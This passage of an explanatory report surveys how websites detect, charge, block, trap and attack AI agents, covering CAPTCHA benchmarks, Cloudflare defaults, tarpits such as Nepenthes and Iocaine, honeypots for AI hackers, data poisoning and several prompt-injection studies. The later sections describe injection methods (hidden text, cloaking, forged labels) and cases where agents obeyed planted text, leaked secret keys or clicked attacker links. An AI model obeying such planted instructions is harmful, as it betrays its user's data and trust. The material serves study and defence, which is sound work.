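The best agents now come close to human performance on simple puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA in a simulated browser. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles on a plain page. The two tests used different puzzles, so this doesn't show exactly how far the model trails people. *HLL* also tested more realistic versions of the task, which cluttered the page with distractions, made the puzzles harder, or checked the model's actions as well as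 its answer. The table gives the success rates of the four strongest models.

| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles | Actions also checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |
| Grok 4 | 58.2% | 48.8% | 9.0% | 11.3% |

The harder puzzles covered only five of the ten kinds, and the action checks covered eight, so the columns are not strictly comparable.

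Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4 scored lowest on the harder puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored lowest when their actions were checked. The check accepts a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags match how the puzzle is meant to be solved. Claude Opus 4.6 aligned a slider correctly 98.3% of the time on a plain page but only 10.0% of the time when the drag also had to pass the check, a weakness that behavioural detectors also exploit.

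Real CAPTCHAs use signals that the benchmark does not reproduce, so a site owner cannot use it to predict how many agents a particular product will stop. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, two agents passed every check, including the CAPTCHAs. AI companies have since released stronger models, which probably do better.

An agent may not need to solve a CAPTCHA itself, because it can hand control to its user, who solves it and lets the agent carry on. The CAPTCHA then shows only that a person was there for a moment. Solving it takes the user a few seconds, but an agent working overnight with nobody watching cannot continue.

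Sites also lose some real customers. If people failed puzzles at the rate they did in *Open CaptchaWorld*, a site would tell them to try again after 6.7% of attempts.

### Payment

HTTP has long had a status code, 402 "Payment Required", but websites hardly used it until Cloudflare introduced Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. The site owner sets a price, and a crawler that requests a page without paying gets a 402 reply stating that price. The crawler can then repeat the request with an agreement to pay, or leave. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the site owner.

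Charging per visit suits AI poorly because a company can crawl an article once and use it many times. TechCentral.ie's *Cloudflare will start blocking AI crawlers by default on pages with adverts* (2026) reports that Cloudflare is therefore moving to payment by use. Publishers would earn money when their content shapes an AI answer, according to Constantin's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (2026). This should be fairer to publishers, but they cannot see how often an AI company's product uses their content, so they would have to trust someone else's count.

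Cloudflare has also announced a tool for charging selected visitors, whether people or bots, for web pages, datasets and programming interfaces, according to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*. Such a charge could suit agents. At one cent a page, a crawler would pay $10,000 to copy a million pages, while someone booking a flight through an agent would pay a few cents. But an agent can get past a 402 ("payment required") reply only if it has a way to pay and its user's permission to spend.

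A site can charge only the agents it recognises, so an agent that passes for a person reads the page for free.

### Cloudflare's defaults of September 2026

The strictest response is to refuse the agent outright, usually with HTTP status 403, "Forbidden". Refusing takes the site almost no effort, but the user loses access through the agent, often without learning why.

Most refusals come from settings in a security product, so the product's defaults matter a great deal. On July 1, 2026, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced new defaults for domains joining its network from September 15. The defaults would block training and agent bots on pages with advertisements and allow search bots everywhere. "Agent" covered assistants that fetch a page for a chat and web agents such as Claude or Gemini driving Chrome. Cloudflare reasoned that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a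 person to see the page. Owners could still allow each kind of bot, block it on pages with advertisements or block it everywhere, as Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* sets out.

Cloudflare changed the plan before it took effect. Lee describes the new defaults in *Say it once*, a post that Rijo (2026) dates to August 21 in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. Most new customers will start with no blocks. Owners who say they earn money from advertisements will get a default request in robots.txt not to train on their content. Lee announces no default block on agents for either group.

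Other accounts still describe the July plan, including Cloudflare documentation updated on August 27. Lacsina reported in *Millions of websites could start blocking AI bots today* on September 15 that the July defaults were taking effect and also applied to existing free customers who had not chosen their own settings.

Lee's version is probably closer to what happened. Lacsina also wrote that crawlers used for both search and training, such as Google's, could be blocked on any site whose owner refused training. But on the same day, Southern (2026) reported in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Cloudflare's new setting still allows such crawlers for search. At least that part of the July plan had changed, which suggests Lacsina was working from the older announcement. It is still unclear whether a new site with advertisements blocks agents by default.

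Whether Cloudflare blocks agents by default matters because Cloudflare is so large and many site owners never change a default. Among the million most popular sites, its network accounts for 40% of the server addresses that Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann could match to an owner. If Cloudflare did block agents by default, an agent might be able to book a hotel but not read an ad-funded review of it, even though the reviewer had never thought about agents. The agent's operator could not tell from a 403 reply whether the site's owner had chosen to block the agent.

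Such a default would also most affect agents that identify themselves. The block covers bots whose operators Cloudflare has verified, plus some unverified ones that it recognises, but an agent in its user's own Chrome browser may get through. Cloudflare wants honest bots to get more access, and argues that operators will fear losing verified status across its network. But verification would not help an agent on a page that blocks all agents.

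### Harm to researchers and other visitors

Blocking also affects researchers who use automated browsers. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) of the University of Bamberg measured how often this happens. They loaded the home pages of 10,000 popular sites in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is built. They ran each browser with a visible window and without one (headless), making 40,000 visits in all.

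Of the sites, 15.2% refused headless Chromium, compared with 6.8% to 7.2% for the other three set-ups. The totals used for these percentages include more than 2,000 sites per set-up that failed to load for technical reasons. Among visits that ended in a loaded page or a refusal, sites refused headless Chromium 21.5% of the time and Chromium with a window 10.1% of the time.

Most of the difference came from headless Chromium identifying itself. The researchers removed the word "Headless" from the headers and returned to the sites that had refused only that set-up, and 590 of the 784 that responded let them in. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that Kang and colleagues recorded carried the same label, so they would probably meet many of the same refusals. But the Bamberg study did not test agents, and all its visits came from a data centre in Germany, which probably raised the refusal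 rate for every set-up.

Whether a site refused a set-up depended much more on its hosting network than on its popularity. On Cloudflare's network, 37.0% of sites refused at least one set-up, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's and 5.1% on Google's. Blocking could also increase quickly, because 46% of successfully scanned sites already checked for browser properties that only automation tools use.

This uneven blocking can distort research on privacy and security. Researchers use automated browsers to count trackers or find insecure pages, and sites on Cloudflare drop out of their samples more often than sites on Google's network. Gundelach and colleagues warn that stratified sampling, which balances a sample across groups of sites, cannot make up for the missing sites. They reviewed 81 papers from leading conferences and found that 83% did not discuss blocking and only 5% reported how often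 it occurred.

Researchers sometimes cannot tell that a site has blocked them. Of 110 Akamai sites that refused a visit, 103 sent a page that did not identify the blocking product, so the refusal looked much like a server fault. Gundelach and colleagues have not measured how much blocking changes published results, but they cite earlier work by Jueckstock and colleagues in which the advertising and tracking domains a crawler encountered varied by up to 19%, depending on its set-up and the sites' defences.

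Measures against agents are likely to harm disabled people, but the harm is hard to measure. The Bamberg study tested no screen readers or other assistive technology. A blind visitor cannot get past a picture puzzle unless the site offers an alternative, and someone who navigates by keyboard may fail a check for smooth dragging. A blind person might also use an agent because a site is hard to operate with a screen reader, and would lose access if the site refused agents.

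Privacy tools cause similar trouble because they hide or change the traits a site uses to recognise an ordinary visitor. The Bamberg researchers did not test these tools either. Cloudflare acknowledges that a system based on trusted identities may not work for people for whom being identifiable is too risky. One option it mentions is private rate limiting, which would cap a visitor's requests without revealing their identity.

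## How do decoy pages and endless mazes trap automated visitors?

When a site refuses a bot, the bot's operator can tell that the site has recognised it and may disguise it better next time. Gergely Nagy, a programmer who hosts his own websites, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that when he answered unwanted crawlers with error pages, some came back under more names and better disguised. They behaved a little better when he sent them junk that looked like a normal page.

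The main argument for decoys is that a site can use them to expose a bot, waste its time or mislead it, and the bot's operator may not notice for a while.

### Hidden links and form fields

The simplest decoy is a honeypot made from a single link:

1. The site owner adds a link to a page and uses styling to hide it from view.
2. People don't click the link because they can't see it. A program that collects links from the page's code finds it along with all the others.
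3. The site records who requests the linked page, and can then block that visitor or watch it more closely.

A hidden form field works in much the same way. People leave it empty, while a simple spam program fills in every field it finds, so the site can discard any form where that field contains text.

Either trap takes the owner a few lines of code and gives ordinary visitors nothing to solve. But Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) concedes that bots now look out for hidden links, which makes them less effective. (The decoy site that Wang and colleagues built served only to collect fingerprints.)

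A web agent that works only from screenshots won't detect a hidden link. An agent that reads the page's code will, but it will generally follow the link only if doing so seems useful for its task, and a link with no obvious purpose rarely helps with a task like booking a flight. Some agents would probably follow one anyway, since two of the agents Kang and colleagues tested clicked a hidden button.

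### Nepenthes and other tarpits

A tarpit keeps a bot busy instead of blocking it. The best-known example is Nepenthes, which a programmer using the name Aaron B. released in January 2025. It generates pages whose links all lead to more generated pages, as he explained in 404 Media's *Developer Creates Infinite Maze That Traps AI Training Bots*, so a crawler that follows every link never reaches the end.

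Nepenthes sends its pages slowly, which saves the site owner's processor time, according to Hackaday's *Trap Naughty Web Crawlers In Digestive Juices With Nepenthes* (2025). *How to block and confuse AI crawlers with nepenthes and fail2ban* describes a setup that waits 5 to 30 seconds per page, generates its text from James Joyce's *Ulysses*, and includes a line asking human readers to leave. It also blocks visitors who keep requesting pages.

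If the wait averages 17.5 seconds, a crawler that requests one page at a time gets through about 4,900 pages a day. Serving those pages takes very few resources. Fetching them also takes few resources for a large AI company, whose crawler has many other connections open to other sites. Aaron B. accepts that crawlers work on a massive scale, but points out that they still spend resources on the maze. An owner can also use Nepenthes to fill the crawler's queue with worthless addresses, which makes the crawler less likely to reach the real pages.

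### Iocaine and its marked links

Nagy's own tool, Iocaine, started as a junk generator and now filters every request to a site. It works like this:

1. Each request goes through Iocaine before the site sends any content.
2. Iocaine checks whether the visitor's name is on a list of known AI crawlers. It also checks whether a visitor that calls itself Chrome or Firefox has left out a header that those browsers send.
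3. Visitors that pass get the real page. The rest get a page of nonsense with about a dozen links to more nonsense. Iocaine writes the text with a Markov chain, which picks each word according to how often it follows the previous one in some source text.
4. Every link in the maze contains a string of characters that appears nowhere else on the site. Any later visitor who requests an address with that string goes straight back into the maze.

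The marked links catch bots that the other checks miss. Running a real browser is expensive, so Nagy believes that many operators collect links with cheap scripts and use real browsers only for some of the visits. A bot using a real browser passes the header check but is caught when it requests a marked address. Nagy estimates that a handful of such checks gets rid of 99% of bots, though he can't count the ones that got through unnoticed.

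According to iocaine's documentation, serving a junk page takes computing resources comparable to serving an ordinary stored file. At the time of the interview, Nagy's server was handling about 260 requests a second, 99% of them from trapped bots, and iocaine was using roughly a quarter of one processor core. But a maze also attracts traffic. Bots once requested marked addresses at about 4,000 a second, when the server could answer only 600, and knocked it offline for a few hours. Nagy got it back online by cutting the connection whenever a request contained the marker, instead of serving a junk page.

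### AI Labyrinth

Cloudflare runs its maze, AI Labyrinth, on its own network, so the customer doesn't pay for the extra load. It launched in March 2025 as an option for all customers, including those on the free plan. Cloudflare generates the decoy pages in advance with an open-source language model and stores them. When it detects a suspected scraper, it inserts hidden links to the decoys into the site's real pages.

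Cloudflare reasons that no person would go four links deep into such a maze, so a visitor who does is very probably a bot. It uses these visits to improve its bot detection for all its customers. The improved detection may well be worth more than the crawling time the maze wastes, but Cloudflare's announcement gives no figures for either.

### How crawlers and agents behave in a maze

For *Feeding the Crawlers*, Silvers (2026) built a website for a fictional company, with an almost endless archive of generated pages. Unlike a slow tarpit, the site let bots load pages at full speed. They made a billion requests in five months, peaking at about 1,500 a second, and one crawler overwhelmed the server. Silvers attributes that crawler to Alibaba's Qwen, though it presented itself as Chrome arriving from a Google search.

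The table shows some of the visitors he counted.

| Visitor | Main purpose | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen | Crawling | 247,607,460 |
| OpenAI GPTBot | Training | 150,735,816 |
| Anthropic ClaudeBot | Training | 63,110,939 |
| Googlebot Mobile | Search | 5,530,934 |
| OpenAI SearchBot | Search | 170,080 |
| OpenAI ChatGPT | Fetching pages for users | 9,274 |

GPTBot made more than 16,000 requests for every one from ChatGPT. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since few people have a reason to ask ChatGPT about a fictitious company, and an agent using an ordinary Chrome browser wouldn't appear under its operator's name.

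Still, the gap fits how the two kinds of visitor work. A crawler's job is to collect pages, so each new page in the maze counts as progress. An agent with a task has little reason to continue once the pages are irrelevant. It might load a few, wait half a minute for each, and then give up or try another site. The user would lose a few minutes and pay for some model calls. A tarpit is therefore a reasonable defence against bulk copying but does little to stop a personal agent.

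### Can junk pages spoil a model's training?

Many people who run tarpits hope the junk will damage models trained on it. Nagy, who was serving about 30 million junk pages a day, cites research suggesting that around 200 malicious pages can ruin a model. He probably means a result described in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), that 250 poisoned documents can give a language model a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The researchers behind that result wrote their documents to create one, and random nonsense is much less likely to do so, however many pages a crawler collects.

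Some of the junk text does reach AI training data. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents generated by Nepenthes, Iocaine and a third tool called Poison Fountain in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that AI developers use for training data. One Nepenthes page had reached FineWeb, a published training dataset. When the researchers ran tarpit text through a standard cleaning process, 16.4% survived, and a small change in punctuation raised that to 91.9%. The filters are easy to fool, but one known page in a huge dataset is far too little to ruin a model.

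### Palisade Research's trap for AI hackers

A site owner can also use prompt injection as a defence, by planting text addressed to any language model that reads it. A separate section covers the hostile version, which is aimed at an agent's user.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, used planted text to find out whether AI agents were already hacking servers on their own. Their decoy was a badly secured server that accepted logins over SSH, a common way to control a computer remotely. They put it on ten network addresses in several countries, gave it domain names that looked sensitive, and listed it on search engines that hackers use.

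The trap used two tests to separate language models from scripts and people:

1. Messages in the login banner, in files and in the output of common commands asked any language model to enter a meaningless command before continuing. A script would carry on with its fixed routine, while a model might comply. If it did, another message asked it to reveal its original instructions.
2. The system measured how long the visitor took to respond. In tests beforehand, agents running on GPT-4o typically replied within 1.7 seconds, whereas a person needs longer to read the message and type an answer.

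Both tests were necessary because speed alone doesn't distinguish a model from most scripts, and a curious human hacker might well follow the planted instruction. One visitor followed it but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov suspected a person.

In about three months, the decoy recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, eight of which possibly came from AI agents. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, an account of the same project, gives a slightly smaller total and reports that seven visitors passed the first test and only one passed both. By December 2025, the project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones, or about one potential agent per 1.2 million attempts.

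The true number was probably higher, because the trap misses any agent that ignores the planted text. The count is also a year old, and agents have become much better at hacking since then.

### Traps that do not depend on obedience

Models are increasingly good at ignoring instructions they find in someone else's content. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built a honeypot that works without overriding the agent's instructions. It offers what look like valuable passwords and keys, but a visitor must first name the model it runs on and write some text, such as a record explaining a change to the system. An attacking agent provides this information to get the keys.

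Models differ in how they write, so their text helps to identify them even if they give a false name. The method picked the right model out of 15 candidates 90% to 92% of the time. In a separate test with four harnesses, it identified the right one in 92% of runs. When told to lie about their names, six models gave less reliable names, but their writing still helped to identify them.

Attackers can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues cite Rouxii, an AI hacking tool that correctly identified open-source honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions included clues to look for, and 19% without them.

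Mantis, an earlier system, uses prompt injection to disrupt an attack. In its "active" mode, it gets the attacking agent to compromise its operator's computer. Pasquini and colleagues consider this a form of hacking back, and so not generally usable. The computer could also belong to an innocent person whose machine the attacker has taken over.

### Do planted instructions keep scrapers away?

Publishers could also use planted text against ordinary scraping. *Web Intellectual Property at Risk* (2025) proposes it as a defence against language models that look up web pages while answering a question. Unlike robots.txt, planted text doesn't depend on the operator's cooperation, because any model that reads the page also reads the text.

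Some sites already plant instructions for AI visitors. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and added results from two search engines for internet-connected devices. Among 15,387 planted instructions, they counted about 4,000 meant to protect content and about 3,000 meant to expose AI bots. Some told the model to stop with an error, and others told it to produce random numbers or repeat a fixed phrase. Site operators themselves had written about four in five of the instructions found in the web crawl.

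The instructions mostly fail. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing such instructions. Smaller models given the page as plain text complied most often, at 8%. When the models could see the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. A scraper would still get nearly all the content of a publisher relying on this defence.

False evidence seems to work better than orders. For *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, tested nine traps on seven models attacking a cloud computing account. One trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the models reached at least one target in 39 of 40 runs without the traps, but in only 2 of 40 with the fake report.

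In Tracebit's tests, which did not include any websites, using all nine traps cut successful runs across the seven models from 70 of 71 to 13 of 70. But eight of those 13 successes came from OpenAI's Astra, in ten runs. The traps mostly made Astra slower and more expensive, raising its average run from 9 minutes to 81 and from $5.55 to $21.77. Tracebit has an interest in impressive results, but it also acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

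### AgentLSD

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled test on websites. The researchers built 11 security challenges in which an agent must break into a deliberately vulnerable site and find a secret string (the flag). They then ran the same challenges with one trap added to the pages. The weakness, the way to exploit it and the flag stayed the same, so any change in the agent's behaviour should come from the trap.

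Six models found 41% of the flags on the clean sites. The researchers then tested the three strongest of the models they ran themselves against all 14 traps, and reported results for the five challenges that the agents solved most often. The last column of the table is for GPT-OSS 120B, the model that the traps hindered most.

| Family | Traps | What the trap does | Loss of solved challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
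| Goal hijack | 4 | Points to a false objective, such as a fake admin page | Large |
| Exploration bait | 3 | Advertises a tempting file or address that is useless | Large |
| False validation | 3 | Makes a wrong answer look confirmed | Moderate |
| Time sink | 3 | Suggests pointless extra work | Small |
| False authority | 1 | Makes a hint look official | Small |

With the traps in place, GPT-OSS failed between half and two-thirds of the challenges it had been solving. Gemma-4 31B failed almost none of the ones it had been solving, and GPT-5 failed some. To save money, GPT-5 was tested on only the five most damaging traps.

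The more consistent effect was wasted effort. Agents that still found the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. In one case, a fake validation page made Gemma take 49 turns instead of about 10, though Gemma still solved the challenge every time.

Golinelli and colleagues also recorded whether agents touched a decoy, and how often they went on to succeed.

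| Model | Runs that touched a decoy | Solved after touching one | Solved without touching one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 39% | 70% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 47% | 28% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 57% | 87% | 85% |

DeepSeek touched decoys most often but moved on after about four steps, while GPT-OSS stayed for about 14. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that being able to leave a decoy matters more than being able to avoid one. This seems plausible, although an agent that is already stuck may explore more and so find more decoys, which would make touching one look more harmful than it is.

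The experiment has other gaps. It had only five runs per combination, no reported significance tests, and no comparison with adding harmless text of the same length. The agents also had no warning that a page might deceive them. Hacking requires exploration, so a shopping agent would probably touch fewer decoys than these agents.

### When a trap catches the wrong visitor

Mazes can trap crawlers by accident, most obviously those of search engines. Aaron B. says that Google's crawler got caught in Nepenthes, and Googlebot Mobile made 5.5 million requests to Silvers's maze. A search engine that finds mostly nonsense on a site may rank the real pages lower. Cloudflare tries to prevent this by showing hidden links only to suspected scrapers and marking the decoy pages so that search engines don't index them. Someone running their own maze can list it in robots.txt, which should keep out crawlers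 that obey the file.

People who use screen readers are harder to protect from these traps because screen readers, like many bots, work from the page's underlying structure. A screen reader may read out a link that is invisible on screen, and a blind visitor might follow it. An owner can also hide the link from screen readers, but a bot can look for the marking that hides it. AgentLSD can place traps in accessibility labels, the descriptions that screen readers read out. Cloudflare writes that human visitors would never see or click its hidden links, but it reports no test with people who use screen readers.

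Marked links can also catch people. Nagy assumes that nobody could know a marked address without having been in the maze. But pages from tarpits have reached Common Crawl, so someone could find one of these addresses in a dataset or in an AI assistant's answer. Iocaine would treat that person as a bot if they opened it.

False content can do more harm than a wasted visit. Cloudflare fills AI Labyrinth's pages with real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation, but Poison Fountain supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues found invented facts, misused programming interfaces or broken logic in 66.5% of Poison Fountain's code samples. Even so, 93.6% of the samples passed a standard filter for training data, compared with 95.0% of real code. If a site mistakes a programmer's AI assistant for a scraper and sends it this code, the programmer may not notice the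 error until something breaks.

Nagy has gone further and sent some trapped visitors a script that freezes Chrome. Requests dropped from about 100 per network address to about five, so he believes the script crashed the bots' browsers. An agent working in its user's own Chrome could also follow a marked link, which would freeze the user's browser, including any other tabs with unsaved work.

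## How can a web page give an agent hidden orders?

Site owners plant text on their pages to stop scrapers and hackers. An attacker can use the same technique, prompt injection, to make an agent send out its user's private data, open a hostile site or buy something the user never asked for.

The attacker can be the site's operator, who controls the server and every page on it, or a third party, who may control only the text of one product review.

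### Why a model mistakes page text for orders

Before each action, the agent's software assembles a single text, called the context, for the model to read. It contains the system prompt, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the content of the current page.

Ordinary software keeps commands and data apart. When a browser displays a forum comment, fixed rules determine which characters are code and which are text to display. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that nothing enforces such a boundary inside an agent's context. Developers can mark where the page's text begins and ends and train the model to ignore orders between the marks. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore those orders, and sometimes it follows them.

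Choi and colleagues describe the problem with a simple formula. The context contains instructions I from the developer and user, trusted data T (such as the author name that a site attaches to a comment) and untrusted data U (such as the comment itself). The attacker adds some text, A, to the untrusted part. The attack succeeds if the model behaves much as it would if A had been among the instructions:

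model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

Training has made agents much less likely to follow hidden orders in familiar attacks. Choi and colleagues ran 935 existing injections against an agent using GPT-5.2 in simulated email, banking and similar services, and only 0.2% succeeded.

Attackers who revise their text succeed far more often. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task, the attacker succeeded on 31% of tasks against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and 79% to 95% against the other five agents. Against Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the attacker succeeded less often when trying to change something in an application (8% and 29%) than when trying only to corrupt the agent's answer (41% and 81%). A real attacker rarely gets 64 tries at the same user, but could rehearse on a private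 copy of the agent.

Agents need to follow many of the instructions on web pages, such as entering a postcode at checkout or accepting a booking site's terms before continuing, so a model can't protect itself by ignoring them all. The agent has to judge which instructions serve its user's task, and an attacker can write text that seems to serve that task.

### Where the attacker can put the text

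Web pages hold a lot of text that people never see. An attacker who controls a page can hide instructions by matching the text's colour to the background, moving it off the screen or putting it in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display. Attackers can also use metadata and accessibility labels. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, cites an experiment by Verma and Yadav on 280 static pages. Instructions hidden in places like these changed the models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. The paper also cites work by Johnson and colleagues in which text planted in a page's HTML had more serious effects, getting agents to leak login details and click on advertisements.

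A malicious font can draw the characters in a page's code as different characters, so people and models read different words in the same place.

Invisible text doesn't reach every agent. Choi and colleagues found that the page-reading tools in the web agents they attacked removed invisible content before passing the page to the model. An agent that works only from screenshots won't see it either, but it can be attacked through images. Small changes to an image's pixels can carry an instruction that a model follows without a person noticing. These images take more work to make than a sentence of text, and most of the experiments below used only text.

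The simplest method is to write the order as visible text in a review, comment, profile or calendar invitation. It stays hidden only because the agent is reading the page instead of the user. This is also the easiest method for a third party, since many sites let anyone with an account post text but not change the page's code.

An attacker can also forge data instead of giving an order. Agents rely on labels that their own software adds to a page, such as a number for each button, and text in a review can imitate those labels. Choi and colleagues did this to shipped products in an experiment described below.

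### Comet and other early cases

In 2025, malicious instructions hidden in Reddit posts misled Perplexity's Comet browser. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites the case from a Tom's Hardware article about security audits by Brave, which makes a competing browser, and the security company Guardio. The attacker was a third party. Reddit did nothing wrong, and anyone with an account could have written such a post.

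Other products had the same problem as Comet. In 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that text in a GitHub issue (a public post reporting a software problem) could send OpenAI's Operator, an early web agent, to a site that collected the user's private data. Another report that year showed that invisible white text in an email could manipulate Google's Gemini in Gmail. In 2026, Choi and colleagues used similar weaknesses to redirect the clicks of three other products.

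### The six classes in "AI Agent Traps"

*AI Agent Traps*, published in March 2026, classifies such attacks by the part of an agent they affect. It defines a "trap" as any web content designed to manipulate or exploit a visiting agent. The classification is based largely on other researchers' experiments.

| Class | Target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | What the agent perceives | An order in text that people can't see |
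| Semantic manipulation | How it reasons | One-sided wording that tilts a summary |
| Cognitive state | Its memory and learning | False records in a database the agent consults |
| Behavioural control | What it does | An order to send private data to the attacker |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends them all after the same scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person overseeing it | Output that exploits the overseer's cognitive biases |

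The classes overlap. An order hidden in an accessibility label that makes an agent leak a password is both content injection and behavioural control.

The evidence is much stronger for some types of trap than for others. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*, Franklin wrote on X that every type has documented proof-of-concept attacks. But the paper describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a more theoretical danger, expected to emerge as more agents interact.

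### Where the 86% figure comes from

The paper's most quoted statistic is that simple injections partially take over agents in up to 86% of scenarios. Franklin and colleagues took it from *WASP*, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, and they mention that attackers fully reach their goals much less often. Others tend to leave out this qualification. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026), for example, gives WASP's result as "attack success rates between 16% and 86%".

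WASP tests agents in isolated Reddit and GitLab environments, where the attacker is another user of the site. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes WASP's security test as 84 combinations of a user's task, an attacker's task and a type of injection. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains the two scores WASP uses. The intermediate score counts a run if the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the end-to-end score counts it only if the agent completes that task.

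The 86% is the highest intermediate score, which counts an agent that started on the attacker's task even if it then got stuck. Evtimov and colleagues found that even the best agents often struggled to complete the attacker's goals. This is only mildly reassuring, since a more capable agent might have completed them.

### Cloaking

A hostile site can show its attack only to agents. This is a form of cloaking, which dishonest sites have long used to show search engines or security scanners a different page from the one people get. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, describes how it could work against agents:

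1. A user asks an agent to research some products, and the agent opens a page on the attacker's site.
2. The server fingerprints the visitor.
3. If the visitor looks like an agent, the server sends a version of the page that contains the attack. People, known security scanners and visitors it can't identify get a harmless version.
4. The agent follows the planted instructions. These may also tell it to finish the user's task, so that the user sees an ordinary answer and suspects nothing.

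This attack requires control of the server, so the attacker has to be the site's operator or someone who has broken in. A person who only posts reviews on the site can't carry it out, because they can't choose who sees their reviews.

Cloaking also makes the attack hard to investigate. A user who opens the page to check it will see the harmless version, and so will a security company whose scanner the site recognises. The site's detection doesn't have to be very good, because it can attack only the visitors it is sure are agents. A shop that wants to refuse agents, by contrast, has to worry about turning away customers. ChatGPT Agent would be an easy target, while an agent in its user's own browser would be harder to identify on the first page it visits.

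Zychlinski, who works at the software company JFrog, calls the result a "parallel-poisoned web" in his paper, but his experiment was small. He built an internal website with a page of technical documentation. When the server detected an agent, it sent a page with a request to authenticate using a secret key stored on the user's computer. He tried this on Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He reports that the attack succeeded in all cases but doesn't say how many times he ran it.

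Three models from 2025 revealed a secret in response to a request on a web page. The experiment did not include a browser agent or a public website. It didn't test whether the server could pick out agents from a realistic mix of visitors, though the fingerprinting studies suggest that it often could. The request was in plain view on the page for agents, so the experiment provides little evidence about orders hidden in a page that looks the same as the human version.

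Franklin and colleagues point out that requiring agents to disclose their identity would also help cloaking sites. A hostile site could choose its attack using the same disclosure that an honest shop could use to let an agent in.

### TRAP: persuading an agent to click

TRAP, the benchmark by Korgul and colleagues, tests whether a third-party attacker can get an agent to click a link or button. It uses copies of Amazon, Gmail, Google Calendar, LinkedIn, DoorDash and Upwork. The attacker can write only in places that users of such sites could plausibly edit, such as a post or the location of a calendar event.

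The researchers wrote 18 ordinary tasks, three for each site. They paired each of seven principles of human persuasion, such as authority and scarcity, with each of five techniques known to manipulate language models. This made 35 injections per task and 630 combinations in all. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked through to the attacker's page. The table also shows how often each model completed its task without an attack.

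| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89% | 13% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 22% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 83% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 67% | 43% |

The average was 25%. LLaMA's low rate probably owes something to incompetence, since it completed only 22% of its tasks even without interference.

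Small changes to an attack had a large effect on its success rate. In a controlled comparison on the Gmail copy, Claude Sonnet 3.7 clicked 46% of the buttons but only 6% of the links. Mentioning the user's task also helped. Replacing a general phrase about access to the content with one about the meeting's details raised the average success rate on one calendar task from 3.3% to 18.6%. An attacker can often guess the task, because people who send an agent to a calendar event usually want to know what the event says.

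Attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other models 74% to 90% of the time. Attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1 worked on other models much less often, so an attacker who doesn't know which model a visiting agent uses would do best to develop attacks against a strong one.

A click is only the start of an attack. Korgul and colleagues measured clicks because the attacker controls everything the agent sees afterwards. Their main test didn't measure what the agents did next, so some might have left the page at once.

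The copies reproduce the layout and functions of the real sites, which makes TRAP more realistic than a test on a bare page. But the researchers wrote the injections directly into the copies. The injections average 787 characters, so many would look strange in the location field of a calendar event. A real site might shorten or remove them, and a person who opened the event would notice them.

### WebTrap: orders spread over several pages

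Most injections instruct the agent to drop its task and do something else, so the user may notice that the task never got done. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack in which the agent pauses the user's task, does what the attacker wants, and then finishes the user's task.

The attacker is a third party who can write on three pages of a site:

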